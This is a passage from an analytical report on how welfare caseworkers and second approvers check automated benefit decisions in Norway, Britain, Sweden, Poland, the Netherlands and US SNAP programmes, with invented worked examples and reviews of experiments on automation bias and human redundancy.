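The researchers warn that these differences could lead to different results under the same rules.

The job has also become more fragmented. Alsos and Strand, in *Digitalisering av saksbehandlerrollen i Nav* ("digitalisation of the caseworker role in Nav"), explain that caseworkers used to follow a case from arrival to decision but now resolve the points that the machines cannot handle. A case that is waiting for a document also normally goes back into a national queue, and when the document arrives, the next free caseworker anywhere in the country picks it up.

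Each caseworker therefore has to trust the software and everyone who handled the case before her. Staff said they often found colleagues' mistakes but mostly just corrected them. Feedback to another unit had to go through a coordinator, which took time, and some staff worried about seeming difficult. As a result, the same mistake could happen again.

Some caseworkers also felt further removed from claimants. One said that reading a doctor's letter about a child with cancer reminds you what the work is about. The researchers point out that this distance can make it harder to judge cases well.

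Because the software completes the simple claims, staff are left with the difficult ones. They used to get a few easy cases after a hard one. New recruits, who used to learn on routine work, now start with complicated claims. One caseworker described a cleaner with 15 employers and said that in such cases staff may have to ring the tax office to find out how the person's income is classified. Another recalled a man whose only business was inseminating animals, and who had kept a detailed list of when he did it to meet a condition about working hours.

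Nav sets production targets for its units, and a difficult claim can take far longer than a simple one. Caseworkers described colleagues who avoided difficult claims. They could choose another of the three cases on their screen, or ask for more documents so that the case went back into the queue. This avoidance came up in almost every interview, although nobody admitted to it and the researchers couldn't say how common it was. The delay can be serious for freelancers and self-employed people, who usually have no employer to advance them the money while they wait.

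A caseworker also has to understand why the software stopped. In parental benefit, for instance, a case stops if the employer's income report doesn't match the registers. Jacobsen notes that an employer may have registered someone under the wrong number or failed to register them at all. If the caseworker assumes that the person's pay has changed, she may settle the action point with the wrong income. She needs to know both the law and where the software's data come from. But Alsos and colleagues found that caseworkers can't always see what the software has already done.

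Staff had mixed views of automation. Many thought it reduced human error and were glad to be rid of routine tasks. One said that people had grieved for the old system at first, but few would go back to it now.

The greatest concern is errors that never reach a caseworker. To help applicants choose the right category, the application form gave examples of occupations in which people often work freelance. These examples didn't follow the legal definition, so an applicant could choose the wrong category. That choice can affect whether the claim goes to a caseworker, so the mistake itself may keep a caseworker from seeing it.

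The threshold for a stop can have the same effect. The software sends a case to a caseworker if the person's income differs by more than 25 per cent from what they earned over the previous 12 months. Several caseworkers thought this threshold was too high. For example, a fall in income from 40,000 to 31,000 kroner a month is 22.5 per cent, so it wouldn't stop the claim.

The claimant then has to notice the error and appeal. To do so, she has to understand how Nav classified her work, how it calculated the amount and what the rules say, often without an employer to help her. Relatively few claimants appeal. Alsos and colleagues nevertheless stress that they have no basis for claiming that this group's legal protection is currently inadequate. The interviews show how errors could go undetected, but finding out how many do would require rechecking a sample of decisions.

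### Matching medical conditions in Britain

Britain's DWP automates a much smaller part of the work on Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. Online applicants describe their condition in their own words. Software finds the closest match on DWP's list of recognised conditions and uses it to register the claim. A caseworker, whom DWP calls an agent, then reviews the whole case and decides whether to award the benefit. *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a DWP transparency record from February 2025, describes the process.

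The record's two main accuracy figures, 35 and 87 per cent, measure how often the software picks the right condition. They do not measure how often DWP reaches the right decision on a claim or how often agents notice a wrong match.

The first version, introduced in July 2020, matched conditions by comparing spellings. It matched 35 per cent correctly, and agents had to correct the other 65 per cent by hand. For example, it matched "chronic fatigue" to chronic renal failure. Slides by Anderton, a delivery lead at the DWP unit behind the tool, list other errors, including complex PTSD matched to a coma and a torn shoulder tendon matched to a termination of pregnancy.

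The newer version compares meanings by converting each phrase into a list of 384 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the condition whose list is closest to that of the claimant's phrase. The model is small and can compare text but not write it, although DWP calls it a large language model. In a test on 360 conditions that claimants had entered, it got 87 per cent right. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

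The record also gives a monthly average of 91.4 per cent, which DWP says it constantly reviews. According to another part of the record, however, a planned check of the new version on live claims is "still outstanding" because operational staff seem content with its accuracy. The 87 per cent figure is therefore better supported.

Unlike Nav's system, the matching tool does not stop when a case is uncertain. It returns the closest match even if that match is poor, and DWP relies on the agent to correct it. The agent gets an on-screen task to check the condition code and the medical evidence, and DWP trains agents not to simply accept the result. About two in three conditions needed correcting with the old version, compared with about one in eight with the new one, so agents now have less reason to expect a mistake.

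The agent's full review gives her a chance to notice problems unrelated to the medical condition, whereas an action point at Nav does not. But it also means that DWP saves much less staff time on each claim. DWP reports that the tool has saved 42,500 hours over 780,000 cases since 2020, or just over three minutes a case. Shelley Hopkinson of the charity Turn2us, quoted in The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, said that faster processing could be positive for people facing long waits, provided they have clear routes to challenge mistakes.

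### Robots that prepare income support in Sweden

Swedish municipalities pay income support to people who cannot otherwise support themselves. Svensson (2019), in *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("the technology is the easy part"), counted 16 municipalities out of 290 that used a robot in these cases or were about to start. In all but one, the robot calculated the benefit and proposed a decision, and a caseworker then decided whether to award or refuse it. Only ten had used a robot for more than six months, too few to draw general conclusions about its effects.

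The robot changed little for some social workers, because their municipalities already employed financial assistants who did the calculations and passed on a proposed decision. The robot now produced that proposal instead. Elsewhere, staff had to print out online applications and type them into the case system because the two programs couldn't exchange data. This is also a kind of manual completion, but it requires no judgement and can introduce typing errors.

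Svensson found that the robot could respond to a wrong entry in two ways. Suppose a claimant pays 9,500 kronor in rent. If she types 95,000, the robot may stop and report an error, which a caseworker then has to sort out. If she types 5,900, the figure looks plausible, so the robot uses it and gets the calculation wrong. Staff will discover the mistake only if they happen to pick the case for a spot check. At first, the robot often stopped and reported errors, which created a lot of extra work. Improvements came slowly because people apply only once a month and some municipalities had no proper test system.

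Before the robots were introduced, staff had routinely examined receipts, rent bills and bank statements. Several found it hard to rely on spot checks alone and wanted to double-check the robot's work. Their concern was reasonable, because a caseworker who sees only the proposal can't know that the rent should be 9,500, even though she formally decides the case. At Nav, the caseworker in Lise's case leaves the decision to the software, but she has the original document and can see whether the due date is right.

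## Whether caseworkers notice the software's mistakes

A Swedish caseworker with the rent bill in front of her could discover that the robot had used the wrong rent, provided she had time to read the bill, knew which charges count as rent and could change the result without getting into trouble. The caseworker's final say, which agencies like to stress, does not help a claimant if the caseworker misses the mistake.

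### Five conditions for a useful check

A single person checking software needs information that the software lacks, enough time, the skill to recognise an error, the authority to correct it, and no penalty for doing so, and any of these can be missing. For example, a caseworker needs the text of the law to catch the wrong threshold behind Amina's allowance of 550, because her payslips would only confirm earnings that are already correct. If the wage register were out of date, the caseworker would need the payslips instead.

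If the caseworker has five minutes for each claim and a recalculation takes fifteen, she will rarely do one, however conscientious she is. She also has to know how to work out the allowance by hand, and she gets little practice once software does it every time. If she does find the error, the system may let her correct Amina's income but not the formula. Even with full authority, she may let the 550 stand, because approving it takes one click, while changing it means writing an explanation and perhaps defending it to a supervisor.

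*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as the work of someone with the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), also lists expertise as a requirement. But a competent caseworker with full authority can still miss the error in Amina's claim without the time or evidence to find it.

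Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another. In the invented referral example, reviewers correct 80 per cent of the wrong results they see, which is hard to achieve. If each of the five conditions holds in 80 per cent of the cases where the previous ones hold, the caseworker corrects only about 33 per cent of the errors (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). The threshold for a worthwhile referral then rises from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent.

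### How often Polish caseworkers changed a profile

Evidence from daily work comes from Polish job centres, which used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A person's profile determined what help they could apply for. People in the second profile could apply for a wide range of services, including training and subsidised work. People in the third could in theory get some assistance, but in practice the job centres had little to offer them, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. So the tool affected access to employment programmes rather than the amount of a benefit.

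The software used the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records. A caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists, including a list of 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The software gave each answer up to eight points and combined the points into two scores, one for distance from the labour market and one for readiness to enter it. It then compared the scores with fixed limits to recommend a profile. The caseworker could accept the recommendation or choose another profile, but had to give reasons only for choosing another.

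Caseworkers seldom overrode the software. AlgorithmWatch cites early statistics in which they overrode just under 1 per cent of results. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) later put the share below 4 per cent.

These figures look like proof that nobody was really checking, but a low override rate alone proves nothing. Two invented offices each handle 1,000 recommendations, and the staff of both override 20 of them:

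| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Errors that staff corrected | 18 | 18 |
| Right results that staff changed by mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that took effect | 4 | 184 |

Office A has accurate software and attentive staff. Office B has poor software and staff who miss nine errors in ten. In general, the override rate is

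p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of those that staff correct, and f is the share of right recommendations that staff change by mistake. One observed number cannot settle three unknown ones. A high rate is no easier to interpret, since the staff could be correcting bad software or spoiling good results.

Other evidence from Poland makes accurate software an unlikely explanation there. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool used unreliable data and a misapplied psychometric model, and that its makers had fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses. The ministry wanted about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others, and it adjusted the formula to produce that split. It later changed the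 target to 70 per cent and 15 per cent. The ministry estimated that this affected the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

A caseworker could hardly have noticed this kind of fault. The woman she was interviewing might have received a different profile for the same answers before the change, but nothing in the interview would reveal that. The caseworker also had no correct answer to check the result against, because the law required only that the help be appropriate to the person's needs. Amina's allowance, by contrast, has a correct amount that anyone can work out from the statute.

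Excessive trust in the computer doesn't explain the low rate well either. AlgorithmWatch reports that, in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These figures record the views of offices rather than individual caseworkers, but they suggest that many staff went along with a tool their own office didn't rate highly. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff did so mostly because they had no time to consider the results in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

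In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) builds on this point, arguing that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on software and neglected their working conditions. Her mixed-methods study of the Polish tool identifies four types of influence on how staff oversee software: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself. An agency can change some working conditions, such as the rule that staff had to give a written reason only when they disagreed with the software, without changing how staff think. Local habits also mattered. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer in effect decided in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment.

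The override rate also missed cases where caseworkers influenced the result through the answers they entered. For example, a man might mention both a bad back and the lack of a bus to the nearest town. The caseworker has to choose one as his main obstacle. If she has learned which option leads to the second profile, she can choose it and accept the recommendation that follows, which the statistics record as agreement. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* makes the related point that a tool meant to standardise decisions still left staff a great deal of discretion in using it. This may have helped individual jobseekers, but it would also have made the data less reliable for judging whether the tool worked.

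### What Norwegian counsellors want from AI advice

Software might ease some of these problems by collecting information and saving time. Andresen and Nygaard (2026) explored this possibility with counsellors at Nav in *Menneske og maskin* ("human and machine"), a report from the research institute Fafo. To assess how much help a person needs to find work, the counsellors piece together that person's history from several systems, a task the report compares to detective work.

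The project team built a prototype that used AI to support these assessments, and counsellors tested and discussed it in four focus groups. The counsellors thought that automatic summaries, "red flags" and notices of missing information could save time and make them less likely to overlook something important. They also thought assessments could become more consistent. An earlier phase of the project had found considerable variation in how counsellors made assessments, and few records of their reasons.

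The counsellors would trust such a tool only if they could see its sources, check its reasoning and override it. If a summary gives the wrong date for an operation, a link to the doctor's letter lets the counsellor check the date. But if the summary leaves the letter out, there is no link, and a counsellor who reads only the summary cannot tell that the letter is missing.

Counsellors also worried that Nav would use the time saved to give them more cases. If summaries cut the time needed to prepare a case from 30 minutes to 15 and each counsellor then gets twice as many cases, counsellors have no extra time to check the summaries.

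Nav funded the project, and the researchers deliberately let the discussion go beyond what current law allows. They studied how counsellors viewed such a tool, so the study cannot show how many of the tool's mistakes counsellors would catch. A counsellor may intend to open every source but not manage to when the waiting room is full.

### The Avola scenario

Staff may be less wary of a rule engine than of AI because they assume that software which simply applies the law cannot be wrong. Caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use a rule engine called Avola when assessing whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Legal experts validated its rules, and the city emphasises in its public register of algorithms that a caseworker makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues examine how that safeguard could fail.

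The researchers used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety engineering. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as the denial of a benefit to someone entitled to it. They then map who controls each part of the system and who receives information about its results. Finally, they look for unsafe actions, including failures to make a necessary correction, and describe how these could lead to a loss. Eight people from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society organisations took part in the study, but no caseworkers or claimants did.

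The researchers' scenario is hypothetical. A public register contains outdated data, perhaps because the claimant failed to report a change or because of a technical fault. Avola applies its rules to the old data and produces a wrong recommendation. The caseworker thinks of Avola as the law in software form, so she trusts the recommendation and approves it. The city then refuses a benefit to someone who qualifies.

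Amina's country could have the same problem. Suppose the population register still lists her former partner at her address, and he earns 2,000. The household income would come to 3,800, above the limit of 3,000, and a correctly coded engine would refuse the claim. A caseworker who checked the refusal against the law would find nothing wrong, because the rule and the sum are both right. To find the error, the caseworker would have to compare the register with Amina's form, which lists two people, or call Amina. Validation by legal experts would not catch the error either, because it tests only the rules.

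A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions Avola's users work in. They may be short of time and may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff when they depart from a recommendation. That check would miss a wrong recommendation that a user accepted, because it covers only departures.

Nobody knows how often anything like this happens. De Troya and colleagues obtained the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. In response to a question about which measures of error it used, the city had written that errors occur but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without a count, that could mean 5 claims in 10,000 or 500. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the document, and they think its gaps are probably due to a lack of expertise or resources. Their scenario shows that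 the safeguard can fail, but it gives no reason to think that Avola often produces wrong refusals.

The claimant can complain, but the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. If she missed the outdated record the first time, she may miss it again unless the claimant points it out. The researchers also warn that staff may settle complaints individually without analysing them together. Ten people could then complain about the same faulty register entry without anyone noticing that their complaints are related.

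### Automation bias and selective agreement

The caseworker in the Avola scenario displays automation bias, because she accepts a result simply because software produced it. Other staff agree selectively, accepting the software's advice when it fits what they already believed and examining it closely when it doesn't. For example, a caseworker who suspects that foreigners exaggerate their rent may accept a foreign claimant's refusal without question but look for a mistake when the software refuses someone she considers honest.

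Both habits can leave the same number of errors uncorrected. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 citizens and 100 foreigners. A caseworker with automation bias might correct 40 refusals in each group, while one who agrees with the software selectively might correct 70 for citizens and 10 for foreigners. Each corrects 80 of the 200 errors, but the second leaves 30 citizens and 90 foreigners wrongly refused. More time might help the first caseworker, though the second could spend it finding better reasons for refusals she already believed in.

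A gap between groups doesn't prove prejudice, since errors in foreign documents may be harder to spot. The agency could test for prejudice by giving staff cases that are identical except for the claimant's nationality. Prior beliefs can also be useful. A caseworker who has handled forty claims from one employer's staff may rightly doubt a wage figure that looks normal to everyone else.

The Polish caseworkers who lacked time or feared their supervisors could disbelieve a recommendation and accept it anyway, which neither habit quite describes. An agency that wants better checks has to know which of these problems it has, because training staff to distrust the software won't help those who already distrust it.

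In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), human oversight made people more willing to use automated recommendations but could make the resulting decisions less accurate. Participants also tended to make smaller adjustments to recommendations with larger errors, the opposite of what a safeguard should do. The researchers expect the balance between greater use and lower accuracy to vary with the software's reliability, the person's expertise and whether she can see and understand the data behind the recommendation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the effect would be among caseworkers with a claimant's file in front of them.

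### Green's criticism of human oversight

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and questioned their reliance on people to oversee algorithms, largely because of doubts like these. He argued that if people cannot do this as intended, the policies reduce scrutiny of government software without correcting its faults, and allow vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

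The Dutch register emphasizes that the caseworker has the final say, which could reassure a reader who would otherwise ask how often Avola is wrong. DWP's promise of a human decision has the same weakness, because even if it is true, critics still don't know the error rate.

Later work, including the Polish override figures and the 2024 experiment, fits Green's doubt that a person in the process is enough. But Sztandar-Sztanderska's research qualifies his explanation, because it suggests that poor oversight also comes from workloads, rules and supervisors, which agencies control. So the failure of a check in one office doesn't show that people are incapable of checking, since caseworkers elsewhere may have more time, the original documents and a more supportive manager.

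Green proposed shifting the main burden of oversight to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency because, unlike a claimant, it can test its own staff and software.

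Approval at the start isn't enough, however, because staff may check less carefully once the software improves, as they might with DWP's medical matching tool. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues for continuously assessing whether human control is effective. An agency could pass the legal tests for meaningful human involvement without knowing how many errors its caseworkers catch.

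### Making one person's check more reliable

An agency can try to improve the first check before it pays for a second person to check decisions. One option is to show the caseworker the evidence before the recommendation. In a case like Lise's, the software could ask "Is the due date 14 May?" or "What is the due date on the card?" A caseworker in a hurry can answer the first question without opening the card, but she has to open it to answer the second. The software then compares her answer with the date Lise entered and stops again if they differ.

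This takes more time, an extra 50 hours per 1,000 cases if it adds three minutes to each, so the agency might reserve it for facts that often turn out to be wrong or for proposed refusals. DWP already does something similar by hiding the risk rating from staff who review Universal Credit advances. But its fairness assessment doesn't compare these staff with staff who see the rating, so it doesn't show whether hiding the rating leads to better decisions.

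An agency can also require reasons for both agreement and disagreement. In Poland, accepting a profile took less work than changing it. Asking for a reason either way would remove that difference, but staff might soon paste in the same sentence every time. It would be better to require staff to name the document or fact that supports the decision, such as the payslip that confirms Amina's income. We can't tell from the Polish figures whether this would have helped, because the one-sided rule was part of a national system, with no comparison group of offices.

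AI could undo the benefit of this measure. Andresen and Nygaard found that counsellors saw potential for AI to take over routine work, including drafting reasons. That would save them time, but if the software writes the reason for accepting its own recommendation, caseworkers could again accept it with one click. To prevent this, the caseworker would have to choose the supporting evidence herself before the software drafted the text.

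Planting known errors tests attention most directly. Airport security services test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to pictures of real luggage. A benefit agency could mix invented claims containing deliberate mistakes into the ordinary workload and remove them before they led to a letter or payment. If caseworkers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the agency would estimate d at about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

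It could then also estimate how many errors staff miss in real claims. If they corrected 30 real errors in a month and d is 60 per cent, there were probably about 50 errors in total, of which staff missed about 20. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. An agency that plants misspelt names will overestimate how well its staff notice outdated incomes. The agency should also tell staff that the tests exist and not use the results to punish individuals, or the tests will add to the fear that discouraged disagreement in Poland. DWP's control cases are similar, but they are ordinary requests without known errors, so they cannot measure how many errors staff catch.

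Finally, agencies can track overrides together with corrections by rechecking a random sample of the results that caseworkers accepted, as well as the ones they changed. Both invented offices had an override rate of 2 per cent. But if each office rechecked 100 accepted results from scratch, using the original documents and the text of the law, Office A would probably find no errors and Office B would find about 19.

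## How a second member of staff verifies a decision

An agency can use planted errors and random rechecks to estimate how many mistakes its caseworkers miss, but most of those mistakes will still reach claimants. To catch more of them, it can require second-person verification, in which an approver must accept a decision before it takes effect.

An appeal also brings in another person, but only if the claimant objects, and usually after the decision has taken effect. Audits happen later still. Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews* explains that states must review a random sample of SNAP cases every month. The reviewers check whether households got the right amount and whether refusals were correct. Under Nav's old system for the lump-sum grant, some offices routinely checked afterwards whether the child had been born, according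 to Jacobsen. A caseworker can also ask a colleague for advice before deciding, but she doesn't have to ask for it or follow it. An approver's role is different because the decision doesn't take effect without the approver's consent.

The practice comes from financial control, where the same person may not both create and release a payment. An employee who could do both could invent a claimant and send the benefit to their own account. If a colleague has to release the payment, the fraud needs two dishonest people. The colleague may also notice a mistake, such as a payment of 57,000 instead of 570. Nav used to select some grant cases for checking under the Norwegian state's financial rules, and Jacobsen lists compliance with those rules among the benefits of the new system.

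A financial check may not test whether the decision is right. If the approver only compares Amina's payment of 550 with the decision that awarded her 550, the two will match, and the approver won't notice the missing 20.

### Sequential and independent checks

In a sequential check, the approver sees the caseworker's result and then accepts it or sends it back. In an independent check, the approver works out her own answer from the same evidence, and they compare results only after both have finished. Hospitals use both methods. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that when two people calculate a drug dose, the second sometimes knows the first one's answer and sometimes doesn't.

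In one version of Amina's claim, her payslips show 1,800 and the wage register shows 2,100, and the caseworker has chosen 2,100. In a sequential check, the approver sees that figure with a note saying "confirmed in register" and has to decide whether to object. In an independent check, the approver sees only the payslips and the register. If she chooses 1,800, she and the caseworker have to find out why they disagree.

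The independent check takes more staff time because two people do the same work and somebody has to settle their disagreements. It also hides the caseworker's reasoning from the second person, who may then miss a mistake in it. In the sequential check, an approver who reads "the claimant confirmed by phone that she works overtime" can check whether the file records such a call. But approvers who start from a finished answer tend to look for reasons to accept it, so the sequential check depends more on how carefully they work.

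### When Nav calls in an approver

Nav's lump-sum grant system creates a task for an approver whenever a caseworker assesses or changes the facts, or uses an override. Two members of staff therefore looked at the case of the applicant whose membership of the national insurance scheme was unclear. In Jacobsen's overview of the work, the approver's task appears for claims that need a professional assessment, but not for claims like Lise's, where the caseworker only confirms a due date.

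The approver therefore checks the caseworker's contribution. If the software decides a claim on its own, neither a caseworker nor an approver sees it. Amina's allowance of 550 would then take effect unchecked, but if a caseworker corrected it to 570, a colleague would have to approve the decision first.

A rule engine is deterministic, so reviewing its result for each claim would mostly repeat the same answer. This is a good argument for the arrangement, but it assumes that somebody has checked the software. For the rule engine, the equivalent of an approver is a second person who compares every code change with the law before the agency puts it into use. When the programmer typed 1,400 instead of 1,500, a few minutes of this checking would have protected 40,000 households from the error.

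The Norwegian rule may also discourage staff from disagreeing with the software, because an override creates work for a colleague and may delay the payment. Polish caseworkers had a similar reason to accept the computer's profile. The quality check on users of Avola likewise covers only cases in which they depart from its recommendations. Nav could make its checks less one-sided by also sending an approver a sample of cases in which the caseworker changed nothing.

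### How many errors remain

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 would be wrong without any human check. Caseworkers look at every decision and catch 70 per cent of the errors, leaving 15. The value of adding an approver depends on how she works and which cases she sees.

The table assumes that a full review takes 30 minutes and a quick look at a colleague's result takes 5. It also assumes that caseworkers altered 100 of the 1,000 cases and that 5 of the 15 remaining errors are in those 100.

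| Approver's check | Errors left | Approver's time | Time per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | None | – |
| Decides every case independently and catches 70% | 4.5 | 500 hours | 48 hours |
| Sees the caseworker's result in every case, tends to defer to it and catches 30% | 10.5 | 83 hours | 19 hours |
| Reviews only the altered cases and catches every error in them | 10 | 50 hours | 10 hours |

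A perfect approver who sees only the altered cases leaves almost as many errors as a deferential one who glances at every case, because 10 of the 15 errors are in cases she never opens. She still spends the fewest hours per error caught, at 10. An agency with few staff could reasonably choose this arrangement, as long as it doesn't claim that two people check its decisions.

The figure of 4.5 is correct only if the two people miss errors independently, which is hard to achieve even if they never speak. Suppose that 35 of the 50 errors are mistyped figures that anyone would notice, and the other 15 come from a rule that everyone in the office learned wrongly. The caseworker and the approver each catch 70 per cent of the errors, but they catch the same 35, so the other 15 remain.

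An approver who looks for different things than the caseworker can do better than the formula predicts. If the caseworker checks the documents and the approver checks the rule against the statute, the approver could find all 15. This is a reason to give the approver different instructions, and perhaps different evidence, instead of asking her to repeat the caseworker's work.

Independent checks also produce disagreements. With the numbers above and no false corrections, both people would catch 24.5 of the errors, neither would catch 4.5, and exactly one of them would catch the other 21. The two people need to discuss those 21 cases or bring in a third person, and the benefit of the second check disappears if they always accept the more senior person's decision.

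### Choosing cases by amount, experience, outcome or chance

An agency that can't afford an approver for every case could require approval only for payments above a certain amount. This fits the financial origin of the practice, since a larger payment puts more public money at risk. But such a limit protects the agency better than the claimant, because an overpayment is more likely to exceed it than an underpayment, and a wrongful refusal, which pays nothing, never does. If the agency applied the limit to the size of a change instead, a caseworker who mistyped Amina's income and cut her allowance from 570 to 370 would trigger the same check as one who raised it by 200.

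Whether a decision needs approval could also depend on who made it. If new caseworkers get 8 decisions in 100 wrong and experienced ones get 2 wrong, an hour spent checking the new caseworkers' decisions will find about four times as many errors. New staff also learn from the corrections, which matters at an agency such as Nav, where recruits no longer start with easy claims. The weakness of this approach is that experienced caseworkers can also make mistakes when the law changes, and someone who has applied the old threshold for ten years may be the last to notice the new one.

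If only adverse decisions need approval, approvers spend their time on the people who stand to lose something. This would help a claimant who was refused because of a wrong household size, but not Amina, because an award that is 20 too low would not count as an adverse decision. The rule could also lead a caseworker in a hurry to grant a doubtful claim because a refusal would need a colleague's signature, or to ask for more documents to put off the decision.

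Random selection has none of these blind spots, but it finds few errors. If an approver reviews a random 5 per cent of the 1,000 decisions, she will see, on average, fewer than one of the 15 errors. The sample is useful mainly because the agency can use it to learn which errors its other rules miss, and because nobody committing fraud can be sure of avoiding a check. A sensible agency would combine a small random sample with one or two of the targeted rules.

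Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act does not require an agency that uses AI to assess benefit claims to involve a second person. The article's two-person rule, under which at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, covers only certain systems for remote biometric identification, such as those that compare faces from a street camera with a database. Even for these systems, the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

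### Experiments on whether two people do better

Psychologists have tested whether two people monitor a machine better than one, though mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. The main worry is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared crews with individuals in a flight simulation, where 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. A computer aid prompted them to respond to events, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants could have caught every mistake by checking their gauges and map, which were always right.

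On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the computer did not announce and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither having a partner nor a message telling them to verify each instruction made a significant difference to either number. Training that explained how people come to rely too much on computer aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not help them notice the unannounced events.

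The pairs in that experiment shared one task, and the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems at the same time. An approver, by contrast, works after the caseworker and may have no other task in the case. The result still counts against the assumption that a second person automatically adds a second check.

Later experiments measured effort directly. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who believed that a crewmate was also monitoring an automated process cross-checked it less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss a surprising failure. Cross-checking did not fall in the same way when the researchers promised to track each crew member's performance and report it back.

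*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments on the same question. Cymek reviews this line of research and describes an experiment in a simulated chemical plant where the loss of effort cancelled the advantage of a second person. Two team members together did not cross-check significantly more of the automated decisions than one person working alone.

These participants monitored a process at the same time. Sequential checks, which are closer to what an approver does, have produced better results. In another chemical-plant study that Cymek reviews, people in the second position checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when the verdicts were hidden. In both versions, two people still found more defects than one.

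Cymek then tested both forms of sequential check with a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Participants looked for the letter E among Fs in blurred images, and only one image in ten contained an E. In the independent version, people working alone found about 40 per cent of the Es, while pairs found 71 per cent. Two people who each find 40 per cent independently should together find 64 per cent, so the pairs did at least as well as expected in theory. They also raised more false alarms, an average of 3 per pair compared with 1.6 for a person alone.

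In the sequential version, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed a partner had made, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks were all correct for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the partner had grown tired. The second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors. In the last quarter, when no marks appeared, they found 34 per cent of the targets by themselves, almost the same as the 36 per cent found by people working alone. Pairs together found 67 per cent.

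In this experiment, seeing a colleague's result did little harm to detection, far less than the fall from 70 to 30 per cent in the invented example. But with about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Cymek suggests that the harm was greater in the chemical plant because participants there had several tasks to do at once.

The experiment also didn't test whether people would remove a wrong mark, because none of the scripted marks was wrong. This gap matters because the approver's main job at Nav is to notice when a caseworker has confirmed something she shouldn't have.

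### From the laboratory to the benefit office

The laboratory task closest to benefit work is probably checking a document for errors. Cymek reports that when a very reliable person had checked the document first, the second reader spent less time on it and missed more of the remaining errors. This did not happen when the first reader was less reliable. An approver may therefore contribute least when she knows that her colleague is excellent, though such a colleague also leaves fewer errors to find.

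Several features of a benefit office could make the problem worse. In the invented example, only 15 of the 1,000 decisions that reach the approver are wrong, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Approvers usually have other work waiting, like the participants in the chemical plant. They also know the person they are checking. The pairs in Cymek's experiments never met, whereas an approver who sends a case back may see the caseworker the next day. Cymek also reviews interviews about double-checking in hospitals, which describe staff who skip the second check under time pressure or defer to a senior colleague.

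Other differences favour the benefit office. An inspector who overlooks a letter E has no reasoning to discuss, whereas an approver can ask the caseworker why she chose the register over the payslips. Having to explain her choice may also make the caseworker more careful from the start. Participants in the first position, whose marks a partner would see, tended to spend more time on each image than people working alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

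The experiments therefore can't show what share of errors approvers catch, but they suggest that an agency should try hiding the caseworker's answer from approvers in the cases where a mistake would do most harm, keeping approvers' workloads low and giving each approver feedback on the errors they missed. By planting errors, the agency could also measure how many the approver catches separately from how many the caseworker catches.

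### Reviewing food assistance before the decision

American states have begun to move checks of SNAP claims from after the decision to before it. *Double check cases before final determination*, by U.S. Digital Response, an organisation that helps governments with technology, recommends that a team review selected cases before the final determination. It says that staff usually review cases after they are completed, often to evaluate the caseworker. Caseworkers can experience this as punishment, and by then the errors have already affected payments.

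Arizona put together a specialised team from several departments, whose members had to pass a test on SNAP policy before joining. U.S. Digital Response found the team "extremely effective" at catching errors before the official quality control reviewers saw them. It then compared the team's data with the quality control data and identified further selection criteria, based on income and benefit amounts, that could catch almost two-thirds of errors.

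That figure is an estimate of what the criteria could find, not a fall in Arizona's error rate. Criteria drawn from past cases also tend to do somewhat worse on new ones. The example is still encouraging because the change needs almost no technical work and a state can make it within days.

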